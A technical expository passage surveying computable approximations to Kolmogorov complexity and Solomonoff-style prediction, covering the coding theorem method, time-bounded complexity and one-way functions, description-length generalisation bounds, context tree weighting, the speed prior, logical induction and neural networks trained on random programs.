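Compressors do badly on short strings because the overhead they add takes up more space than the compression saves. In a comparison that Zenil reports, compression sorted 12-bit strings into only two to four groups. The coding theorem method is meant for strings of this length. It uses Leonid Levin's theorem about m(x), the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints x and halts. Levin proved that −log₂ m(x) differs from K(x) by at most a constant, so a string that random programs often print must have a short program.

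The method replaces m(x) with a count. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, define the estimate as

−log₂ (number of small machines that print x / number that halt).

Zenil's review lists the results for all 15,059,072 Turing machines with three states and two symbols. The string 00000 makes up 0.0000969 of the outputs, and 00011 makes up 0.0000219. The negative base-2 logarithms of these frequencies give complexity estimates of 13.3 and 15.5 bits, so 00000 ranks as simpler.

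For two-dimensional patterns, Zenil and colleagues ran four-state machines that move around a grid. The calculation took 12 days on 25 processors and covered about 3.6 trillion runs, including those whose results were inferred from symmetry. About 492 billion of them halted, producing 1,068,618 different patterns. Nobody knows the longest halting time for these machines, so they stopped each run after 1,500 steps. When they ran a sample of 33.4 billion machines for up to 2,000 steps, the slowest to halt took 1,483.

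Vitányi raises three main objections. First, the proof of Levin's theorem uses a complicated decoding machine, so the constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities of perhaps 20 bits or less. Second, a formula in one of the papers gives "probabilities" that add up to infinity. Third, the invariance theorem doesn't hold for every universal machine. For example, if a machine accepts a program only when it is written out twice, every complexity doubles.

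Zenil replies that each experiment's frequencies add up to one by design, and that the method isn't claimed to compute K or to have the constant under control. Yet he also quotes a statement from the project's online calculator that the constant is "apparently" under control. His empirical argument is better. Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems rank the most frequent short strings similarly, and the estimates rise with the number of instructions in the smallest machine that prints a string. He adds that compressors have a constant of their own, which their users rarely mention.

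The agreement between formalisms is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one arbitrary choice of small machine, but it doesn't show that 00000 has a complexity of 13.3 bits on a specified universal machine. We could use the frequency table to build a code that represents 00000 in about 13.3 bits, but the complete program would also have to recompute the table, which would make it much longer than a program that just writes out the five digits.

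For longer strings, Zenil uses the block decomposition method, which cuts the string into blocks, adds up the estimates for the different blocks, and adds log₂ of the number of times each block occurs. The total cannot be an upper bound in general, though he calls it a candidate for one, because the formula ignores the order of the blocks. A string made of 500 copies of 00000 and 500 of 00011 gets a total of about 47 bits in any order. There are about 2^995 possible orders, and fewer than one in 1,024 of the resulting strings has a complexity below 984 bits.

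### Assuming a class of sources

A statistical assumption can supply the missing lower bound. The estimate in *A safe approximation for Kolmogorov complexity* (Bloem, Mota and colleagues, 2014) relies on the data coming from a source in a known class.

To see how this can work, recall that when a hypothesis P generates x, K(x) is more than k bits below −log₂ P(x) with a probability of at most 2^(−k). When we know only that P is on some list, we can use a mixture Q of the whole list. By dominance, −log₂ Q(x) exceeds −log₂ P(x) by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the weight of P in the mixture. Therefore

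probability that K(x) < −log₂ Q(x) − log₂(1/w) − k is at most 2^(−k).

In the other direction, K(x) is at most −log₂ Q(x) plus the length of a program that computes Q and a small constant.

Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times and use the three-hypothesis mixture, in which "fair coin" has a weight of 1/4. Unless the tosses are all ones or alternate perfectly, −log₂ Q(x) is 1,002 bits. Subtracting 2 bits for the weight and 10 for k gives a lower bound of 990 bits on the complexity, with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. This guarantee does not apply if the data came from a source other than the three hypotheses, such as a short program with a random seed.

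### Short lists

Fast methods can turn a string into a short list containing a nearly shortest program for it. Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues (2013) prove in *Short lists with short programs in short time* that, for the usual kind of universal machine, n² candidates are enough for an n-bit string. For 1,000 bits, that is a million candidates instead of roughly 2^1000.

The proof starts with a fixed graph that links each string to n² possible codewords. A procedure runs all programs in parallel. When a program of k bits prints x, the procedure gives x one of its free codewords of about k bits. The links in the graph are spread widely enough that a free codeword is always available, even though requests arrive one at a time and assignments are permanent. To decode a codeword, we rerun the procedure until it assigns that codeword to a string.

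The list for x contains all the codewords linked to x, so we can read it off the graph without running any programs. We then know that one of these million programs is nearly the shortest, but not which one or how long it is. Bauwens and colleagues cite a related result about lists of possible values for the complexity itself. For every large enough n, some strings of length n need a list whose size is at least a fixed fraction of n. The trivial list, which includes almost every number up to n, is longer than this minimum by at most a constant factor.

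Exact complexities of many strings would also contain information about the halting problem. *Approximations of Kolmogorov Complexity* (Epstein, 2020) proves that a table of 2^N different numbers and their complexities shares at least about N bits of information with the halting sequence, which records which programs halt. For a million numbers, the bound is about 20 bits.

### Adding a time limit

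The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of a shortest program that prints x within t steps. The limit t is usually a function of the length of x, such as n² steps for n bits. We can compute Kᵗ by running every program not much longer than x for t steps. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 such programs for a 100-bit string, and trying them all at a billion programs per second would take about 80 trillion years.

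The length of any program that prints x within the time limit is an upper bound on both Kᵗ(x) and K(x). A lower bound on Kᵗ(x) is not necessarily a lower bound on K(x), because a shorter program may print x after the limit.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connects the difficulty of computing Kᵗ with the foundations of cryptography. A function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate for a one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only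 if they do.

Liu and Pass call Kᵗ mildly hard on average if, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm computes it incorrectly on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings once n is large enough. They prove that Kᵗ is mildly hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than n, such as 1.01n steps.

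The proof of one direction uses a function based on the definition of Kᵗ. Its input is a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, and its output is ℓ and whatever the program prints within t steps. If an algorithm could usually invert this function, we could find Kᵗ(z) for most z by using it to look for a 1-bit program that prints z, then a 2-bit program, and so on until it found one. If Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute, this method must fail often enough that the function is at least weakly one-way, and a standard construction turns it into a strong one-way function.

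The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs have low Kᵗ, because the seed and the generator make a short program, while nearly all random strings have high Kᵗ. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ would therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. An algorithm that is correct only on most strings could fail on all the generator's outputs, since these are a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore use generators that add only a few bits to the seed, which makes the outputs a larger share of all strings.

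The complexity of a random string is easy to estimate roughly. Reporting the string's length, 1,000 for a 1,000-bit string, is accurate to within about 20 bits for all but one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm only slightly more reliable than this trivial method would break every one-way function. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam, as cited in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), considered data that are not uniformly random and showed that one-way functions exist exactly when K is hard to approximate on average for data that an efficient program can generate.

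The generator argument also gives a time-bounded counterpart to Chaitin's theorem. Suppose an efficient algorithm certifies for some strings x that Kᵗ(x) is more than half the length of x, and is never wrong. It cannot certify any output of a generator whose outputs are several times as long as its seed, provided t allows the generator to finish. If it certified even 1 per cent of random strings, it would therefore distinguish random strings from the generator's outputs. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can certify high complexity without error for more than a negligible share of random strings, even though brute force could do so for nearly all of them.

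### Efficient prediction

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved a matching result for prediction in 1990. They considered samplers, which are efficient programs that turn random bits into data. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) describes the task as taking a sampler's output and efficiently drawing random bits that could have produced it, with nearly the correct probabilities. To predict the next observation, we draw random bits that fit the observations so far and run the sampler one step further. Impagliazzo and Levin called this universal extrapolation and proved that it is possible for every sampler exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

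A pseudorandom generator shows how much this limit can worsen prediction. Suppose a generator with a 128-bit seed and a 5,000-bit program produces a million binary digits. By dominance, and leaving aside the machine-dependent constant, the universal prior's total log loss is at most about 5,200 bits. If the generator is secure, every efficient predictor has a total log loss close to a million bits, because it can hardly do better than guess.

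If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn every source that an efficient program can generate. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), this holds even if the learner sees polynomially many observations and is allowed a constant error. The paper proves a similar limit for quantum learners, assuming a quantum analogue of one-way functions exists.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, construct strong learning algorithms on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world without one-way functions in which many search problems are still hard on typical instances. Anyone who trusts modern encryption should expect that one-way functions do exist, and that no efficient method will predict every efficiently generated source. But Goldberg, Nanashima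 and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, point out that these results concern very general learning problems, and that narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

### When an upper bound is enough

Many guarantees in machine learning require only a short description of a hypothesis, not the shortest one. A hypothesis here is a rule that labels examples, such as a spam filter. Goldberg and colleagues explain informally that if a short hypothesis fits the observed labels, it is unlikely to do badly on new examples.

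Before seeing any data, we choose a code that gives each hypothesis a string of bits, with no codeword the beginning of another. Let L be the length of a hypothesis's codeword. If the m training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of a hypothesis chosen in advance is more than ε below its true error with probability at most e^(−2mε²). We set this limit equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solve for ε, which gives the square root. The values of 2^(−L) for all the hypotheses add up to at most one, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one hypothesis is at most δ.

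With a description of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.059. A filter that mislabels 2 per cent of the training messages therefore has a true error of at most 7.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The same filter may have a 2,000-bit codeword that nobody has found. Using it would lower the added term to 0.026, but the bound with 10,000 bits is still valid.

We must fix the code before training. Otherwise, someone could design a code that gives the trained filter a one-bit codeword and report an added term of 0.0014, which would guarantee nothing. We can choose the best of 1,024 codes after training if all of them were fixed beforehand and we add 10 bits to identify the choice. Even a valid bound can be useless if the description is too long. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a plain description of 16 billion bits, so with a million examples the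 added term is about 74, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds need fewer bits to describe such networks because they don't specify each weight exactly. We fix a prior distribution over hypotheses before seeing the data, then choose a second distribution that may depend on the data. In a common version, the relative entropy of the second distribution from the prior replaces L ln 2, and ln(2√m/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The bound then applies to the average error of hypotheses drawn at random from the second distribution.

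Suppose a small network has 1,000 weights, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and works equally well when each weight varies within an interval of width 0.02. The relative entropy is then ln 100, or about 4.6, per weight. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.048, compared with 0.105 if each weight is written out with 32 bits.

### "No simpler hypothesis fits"

Practical estimates can show that rule A has a shorter known description than rule B in a specified code. Showing that A is simpler than B would also require a lower bound on B's complexity. If the known descriptions are 5,000 bits for A and 8,000 for B, B may still have a 3,000-bit description that nobody has noticed. Similarly, a researcher who finds a 10,000-bit rule that fits the data perfectly would have to rule out every shorter program, including ones that run for a very long time, to show that no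 simpler rule fits.

A researcher can sometimes prove a lower bound on complexity by restricting the class of hypotheses and their running time. There are about a billion programs of fewer than 30 bits. If each may run for at most a million steps, a computer that executes a billion steps per second can test all of them on one example in about 12 days. Only the programs that pass need testing on the next example. If no program passes every test, the researcher has shown that no program of fewer than 30 bits fits the data within that time limit on that machine.

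Theory suggests that no fast method will replace this search in general. In agnostic learning, the labels may be noisy, and the learner only has to do about as well as the best available rule. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that even roughly approximating the minimum description length of programs in this setting is hard on average if and only if NP is hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers expect some of these problems to be hard on typical instances.

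### Simplicity in neural networks

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues tested whether networks favour simple functions even before training. Each function takes seven binary inputs and gives a yes or no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3.4 × 10^38). The researchers repeatedly set the weights of fully connected networks at random and recorded how often each function appeared.

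As Sterkenburg describes the result, the probability of a function tracked 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. If the match were exact, a function with a K̃ of 30 bits would appear about a billion times as often as one with a K̃ of 60 bits. Different ways of drawing the random weights made little difference. Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias towards simple functions by using much larger random weights, which made the networks behave chaotically. Those networks generalised worse on simple target functions.

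Part of the link between probability and Kolmogorov complexity holds for any choice of compressor. If a function appears with probability 2^(−20), we can describe it with about 20 bits plus a program that computes the sampling probabilities. Functions that appear often are therefore simple, up to the length of that program. The experiment can't establish the converse, that functions with short programs appear often, because K̃ detects repetition but may miss other patterns. For example, a seven-input function whose 128 answers come from the binary digits of π would have a high K̃.

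Mingard and colleagues call K̃ a proxy for the true but uncomputable Kolmogorov complexity, and see a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the bias is interesting and possibly significant, but thinks that calling it a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior adds little. Every predictor favours strings that are short in some code, and so has a simplicity bias of some kind. He argues that researchers still have to work out which data suit this particular bias. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the experiment, whose explanation of why networks generalise requires the bias to match the structure of real data and doesn't depend on the concept of Kolmogorov complexity.

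### Asking language models for short programs

Language models that write code offer another way to search for upper bounds. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program it can that prints it. The sequences come from audio, text and DNA, and from randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the natural and the synthetic sequences. Models trained on synthetic sequences compressed new synthetic ones better than earlier methods did, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data.

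Scores from 2024 models are weak evidence of how current models perform. But with any model, finding a short program that outputs a sequence gives an upper bound on the sequence's complexity, and failing to find one is not evidence that the sequence is complex. The bound doesn't need to include the model's size as long as the program runs without the model. If decompression required the model, we would have to count its weights too.

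### Complexity for observers with limited computing power

The million digits from a 128-bit seed have low Kolmogorov complexity, although no efficient observer can find a pattern in them. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for such observers in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They consider programs that assign probabilities to data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. That program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The expected number of bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

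The digits from the seed then have low epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, like coin flips. A large body of text has much more epiplexity, because a longer program that captures grammar and facts shortens the encoding of the text by more bits than it adds to the program. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks, partly by measuring how far the loss stays above its final value during training.

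Unlike compressed lengths, these estimates don't bound the quantity they estimate. Any model that meets the time limit gives an upper bound on the minimum total length of the program and the encoded data. But only the best program gives the correct split between structure and randomness, and nobody can tell in general whether training has found it. If a model takes 1 million bits and encodes the data in 9 million, the best total is at most 10 million. The best program might still take 3 million bits and encode the data in 5 million, or take 1,000 bits and encode the data in 6 million. The epiplexity could therefore be larger or smaller than the first model's length.

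## Which computable predictors come with guarantees?

Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor does nearly as well as every other computable predictor. But a program can do nearly as well as every member of a smaller class, and such guarantees exist for classes ranging from a short list of forecasters to every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. The guarantees differ greatly in how much computation they require and how soon they become informative.

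### Finite mixtures

Suppose a program runs 1,024 predictors and averages their probabilities, starting with equal weights and updating them by Bayes's rule. A predictor's total log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole sequence. By dominance, the mixture's probability is at least w(i) times that of predictor i, where w(i) is the predictor's starting weight, so

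mixture's total log loss ≤ total log loss of predictor i − log₂ w(i).

With a starting weight of 1/1,024, the last term is 10 bits. This is the total for the whole sequence, so it averages 0.00001 bits per observation over a million observations. Doubling the number of predictors adds one bit.

The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses every observation. The members can be weather models, neural networks or people, as long as they produce probabilities. Sterkenburg places results like this one in a field called prediction with expert advice.

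The bound compares the mixture only with the best single member over the whole sequence. If one member predicts the first half perfectly and another the second half, both may do badly overall. We can add every combination of two members and a switching point to the list. A million observations give about a trillion combinations, which raises the bound from 10 bits to about 40. Running each combination separately would be slow, but they all use the same 1,024 sets of forecasts.

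### When every member is wrong

The regret bound still holds if none of the members is the true source, but the posterior no longer measures the probability that a member is true. For example, suppose a mixture gives equal prior weight to two coins, one that gives a 1 with probability 1/4 and one with probability 3/4, but the data come from a fair coin. Each 1 triples the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin, and each 0 divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of ones and zeros typically differ by about 100. If the ones are ahead by 100, the posterior odds for the 3/4 coin are 3^100 to 1, although neither coin in the mixture produced the data. Over endless tosses, the lead switches between ones and zeros again and again, so the posterior swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

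The mixture's total loss is always within 1 bit of the better coin's. But each coin loses about 1.2 bits per toss here, while a forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 loses only 1 bit per toss.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a less artificial example in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input variables to noisy data. The models assumed equally large noise everywhere, but the noise in the data varied from point to point. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models that were further from the truth. This can happen because an average of bad models sometimes predicts better than any one of them. For instance, if the two coins above are weighted equally, their average probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2.

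Their remedy is to raise each model's likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data, so that evidence counts for less. With a power of 1/2, data that would favour one model by 1,024 to 1 favour it by only 32 to 1. This weakens the worst-case guarantee. For a fixed power of 1/2, the standard regret bound for 1,024 models doubles from 10 bits to 20.

### Context tree weighting

In 1995, Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting, a method that mixes an enormous number of models without running them separately. Each model is a binary source in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. The bits that matter are called the context, and their number can vary. After a 1, for example, the probability that the next bit is a 1 might be fixed, while after a 0 it might also depend on the bit before the 0. We can draw such a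 source as a tree whose leaves are the contexts, each with its own probability that the next bit is a 1.

*Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls the method a "double mixture" because it averages over all trees and, within each tree, over all probabilities at the leaves. The average at a single leaf is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in that context, it assigns probability (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1.

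The smallest useful case has two levels, a root and one leaf for each value of the previous bit. Suppose the data are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, preceded by a 0.

1. Ignoring context, the data contain four ones and four zeros. Multiplying the estimator's eight successive probabilities gives 35/32,768, or about 0.001.
2. With context, a 1 followed every 0, four times in all, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 35/128. A 0 followed every 1, also four times, with the same probability. The product is about 0.075.
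3. The mixture gives half its weight to each possibility, so its probability for the data is about 0.038. Its total loss is 4.7 bits, compared with 8 for a forecaster who always says 1/2.

The model with context now has a posterior of 70/71, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.89. A deeper tree repeats this calculation at every node. Let s be a context and 0s and 1s the two longer contexts that end in s. Then

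P(s) = ½ × (estimator's probability for the bits that follow s) + ½ × P(0s) × P(1s),

except at the maximum depth, where P(s) is simply the estimator's probability. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes that match the recent past. With a depth of 24, the number of possible trees has about three million digits, but the program updates only 25 nodes per observation.

The regret bound has two parts. A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes in all, and each involves at most one half-and-half choice, so the tree's weight is at least 2^(−(2k−1)). The estimator adds a cost at each leaf. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) gives a bound equivalent to 1 + ½ log₂ m bits for m observations, relative to the best fixed probability in hindsight. For n observations, with n at least k, the total is

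regret ≤ (2k − 1) + k + (k/2) log₂(n/k).

Against a source with four contexts, this is about 47 bits for a million observations, on any sequence. The method is close to the best possible for its class, since a theorem by Jorma Rissanen puts the minimum at about (k/2) log₂ n bits, or 40 here, ignoring constants. *Context Tree Switching* modifies the recursion to cover a larger class with a similar amount of computation.

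Context tree weighting can fail on very simple patterns outside its class. One example is a sequence that starts with 31 random bits, not all zero, and in which each later bit is 1 if exactly one of the bits 3 and 31 places earlier is 1, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program predicts every bit after the first 31. But over a full cycle of about 2.1 billion bits, every 24-bit context is followed by zeros and ones equally often, except for one context where the counts differ by one. Context tree weighting with a depth of 24 therefore loses about 1 bit per observation. Increasing the depth to 31 brings the pattern into the class but doesn't help during the first cycle, because no 31-bit context occurs twice.

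### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a computable relative of the universal prior. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it along with a variant that is easier to state:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / (steps p takes to print x), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

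This penalty makes S computable. Suppose we run every program for 1,000 steps. Any program that prints x later has a term below 2^(−length(p))/1,000. The values of 2^(−length(p)) add up to at most one, so the missing terms total less than 0.001. The universal prior M has no such error bound, because a slow program can contribute as much to M as a fast one of the same length.

Computing S is still impractically slow. S assigns a patternless string of n bits a value around 2^(−n) or lower, so a useful prediction requires an error smaller than that, which means running programs for more than 2^n steps. In that time a program could read more than 2^n input bits, so the number of possible inputs is at least doubly exponential in n. Filan and colleagues prove that doubly exponential time is enough to compute their variant. For sequences that some program prints in polynomial time, exponential time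 is enough.

The definition also gives a loss bound. If a 1,000-bit program prints the first n observations within n² steps, then S(x) is at least 2^(−1,000)/n². Counting any missing probability as a loss, the speed prior's total log loss is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 1,040 bits for a million observations. The universal prior's bound stays at about 1,000 bits however long the sequence is. If the program needs 2^n steps, the speed prior's bound becomes 1,000 + n bits, which is worse than the n bits lost by always assigning probability 1/2.

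Filan and colleagues extend the guarantee to random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Again, the extra loss grows with the logarithm of n. Schmidhuber's original prior is harder to analyse. It weights each program p by roughly 2^(−2 × length(p)) divided by its running time. A program that prints n typical coin flips must be about n bits long, so this prior gives the flips a probability of around 2^(−2n), while their true probability is 2^(−n). Filan and colleagues show that the original prior predicts sequences that programs print in polynomial time, but leave open how well it predicts random sources.

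No algorithm can compute the speed prior's predictions quickly. Putnam's adversary runs the predictor and makes it lose about 1 bit per observation, or about n bits over n observations. If the adversary's program has L bits, then by the loss bound n is at most about L plus the logarithm of the adversary's running time. That running time must therefore be at least about 2^(n − L), and nearly all of it is spent computing the speed prior's predictions.

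### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The predictors described so far forecast observations. A program may also need a probability for a mathematical statement that it has not had time to check, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. The rules of probability require every provable statement to have probability 1 from the start, and no program can meet that requirement.

One could try to adapt Solomonoff's method by drawing random programs that print answers to a list of yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and keeping those whose answers have all been correct so far. The predicted probability of a yes to the next question is then the chance that a program drawn and kept this way prints yes.

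This fails when questions are linked. Let a and b be two bits that take a long time to compute. Until there is time to compute them, no program can do better than to treat each as an independent coin toss that gives 1 with probability 1/3. An early question asks whether a and b differ, and the right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A later question asks whether b is 1. By then, a is easy to compute but b is not, so the right probability is 1/3.

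A program can answer the early question at random and then answer the later one with the value of b that would make the early answer correct. If the early answer was right, the later one is right too. A program that answers the later question with another random guess has to guess correctly twice. After many such pairs of questions, nearly all the surviving programs reuse their early guesses, so the method gives b = 1 a probability of 4/9 or 5/9, depending on a. But the early guess was random, so it contains no information about b.

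### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, sets a different standard, based on a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the forecaster's probability is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day. Over time, a theorem prover publishes new theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, summarises the criterion as roughly that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time earns unlimited profits from a limited risk.

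Some statements will never be proved or disproved, so the criterion needs another way to value shares. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would price a statement's provability rather than its truth. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that obeys the basic rules of logic and fits the theorems proved so far. For example, once the prover shows that P and Q can't both be true, one share of P and one share of Q are together worth at most $1.

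The algorithm sets the prices for day n as follows.

1. Take the first n trading programs from a list of all of them. Each program's orders must vary continuously with the prices.
2. Cancel any orders that could lose more than a trader's budget, and scale down the rest so that all the traders together can lose only a limited amount.
3. Add up the remaining orders, as if they came from one combined trader.
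4. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from the day's orders, whatever turns out to be true.

For a single statement, such a price always exists. If the combined trader still buys at $1, a price of $1 leaves no room for profit. If it still sells at $0, a price of $0 leaves none either. Otherwise, its demand is zero at some price in between. For many statements, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The combined trader gains at most $1 in total over all days. Any trader with unlimited profits and limited losses would give the combined trader unlimited profits too, so no such trader exists.

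Calibration follows from the same reasoning. If 90 per cent of the statements priced at 0.7 turned out to be true, a trader could buy shares in all of them and make an average of 20 cents per share. In the linked-questions example, a trader could sell shares in "b = 1" at 4/9, pay out on a third of them and make an average of 11 cents per share. The exact guarantee is weaker than ordinary calibration. For a series of statements that an efficient program selects and the prover eventually settles, the average gap between price and truth returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the gap stays near zero only when the answers also arrive soon enough for traders to learn from them.

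These guarantees don't limit the error on any particular day. If we replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion, because it rules out only unlimited profits.

No computable rule can give, for every statement, a day by which its price in a logical inductor has settled. In a logical inductor, prices of proved statements tend to 1 and those of disproved statements tend to 0. Suppose a program could compute, for each statement, a day from which its price stays within 0.25 of its final value. We could then write a program q that looks up the price of "q prints 0" on that day, prints 1 if the price is above 1/2, and prints 0 otherwise. If the price is above 1/2, q prints 1, so the statement is false and its final price is 0. Otherwise q prints 0, so the statement is true and its final price is 1. In both cases the price on that day is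 at least 1/2 away from its final value, which contradicts the assumption.

### Training networks on random programs

Neural networks can imitate the universal prior with much less computation, but with weaker guarantees. The network is trained on the outputs of many random programs, each run for a limited time, and learns to predict each output symbol by symbol. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the distribution of these outputs, which is a time-limited version of the universal prior. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the predictions of this time-limited version.

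Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this idea in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Their programs used a minimal language with seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. The researchers built three sizes each of five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent design), and trained each network on 64 million sequences. The largest transformer had only six layers, very few by current standards.

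The most informative test used data from random context trees up to 24 levels deep. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for these sources. The largest transformer matched its performance, and the largest LSTM came close.

The optimum is unknown for the data from random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. They computed the bound by removing redundant instructions from the program that produced each sequence and counting 2.8 bits for each remaining instruction. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. This is an achievement, because the networks had no access to the programs, but it doesn't mean that they beat or came close to the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound loose, since other, shorter programs may print the same output.

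Only about one in 5,000 of the random programs printed anything irregular. Networks trained on the programs' output did slightly better than before on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. When the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions quickly got worse after the 256th symbol. LSTMs predicted the longer sequences best.

### Later experiments

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced random programs with random neural networks. His method passes noise through an LSTM with random weights, feeds some of the output through another one, and trains a transformer on the results. He tested the transformer on six simple datasets absent from its training data. It did better than chance on all of them and beat a simple Markov model on some, and larger transformers did better. Bloem also proved that each extra pass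 yields a distribution that dominates the previous one up to a constant factor, but this factor worsens with every pass, which adds a fixed number of bits to the regret bound.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a second network choose the programs. This second network is rewarded for programs whose output teaches the first network something in line with its recent progress. An earlier reward for unpredictable output failed because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes. Although the networks were not trained on any natural data, their loss on text, images, speech and music fell predictably as computing power increased. Networks trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly.

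This is good evidence that program output contains patterns that are useful elsewhere. The test is imperfect because Cowsik and colleagues used losses on text and DNA to choose the training settings. The result adds little to the theory of Solomonoff induction. The mixture of programs changes throughout training, so there is no fixed prior whose weights could give a regret bound.

### How much does imperfect training matter?

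*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the prediction error of a network that approximates a mixture. The gap η is the network's expected total log loss minus the mixture's, on data drawn from the mixture. Averaged over sources according to their prior weights, the network's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most η × ln 2.

For a single source with weight w, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. Suppose the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million to a particular opening of a sequence. A network could predict 1/2 for each of the 10,000 observations after this opening and otherwise copy the mixture. The gap would be at most 10,000 bits times one in a million, or 0.01 bits, which is too small for any practical test to detect. But on a predictable sequence with this opening, these forecasts of 1/2 add 5,000 to the network's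 total squared error.

The example is simple enough to check by hand. The other theorems come from a very recent preprint, and Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

Training on more data from a rare family of sources reduces the problem. If the family makes up 1 per cent of the training data, the extra error on it is at most of order 100η plus a small term, however rare the family was under the original prior. Changing the universal machine can make the problem worse. If translating between two machines takes 20 bits, the factor multiplying η can reach 4^20, or about a trillion.

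The guarantee is also hard to use because it requires a value for η, the amount by which a network's expected loss exceeds the entropy of the data. Context tree weighting gives that entropy for data from context trees. Nobody knows the entropy for random programs, so even when a network's loss is low, we can't tell how much of it is avoidable.

### What a trained network cannot inherit

A trained network is a program, so Putnam's adversary can construct a sequence that defeats it. If the network sees only the last 256 symbols, this sequence eventually becomes periodic. The adversary's next symbol depends only on those 256 symbols, so once the same 256 recur, everything after them repeats. The period may be extremely long, but the ideal predictor would still learn the sequence.

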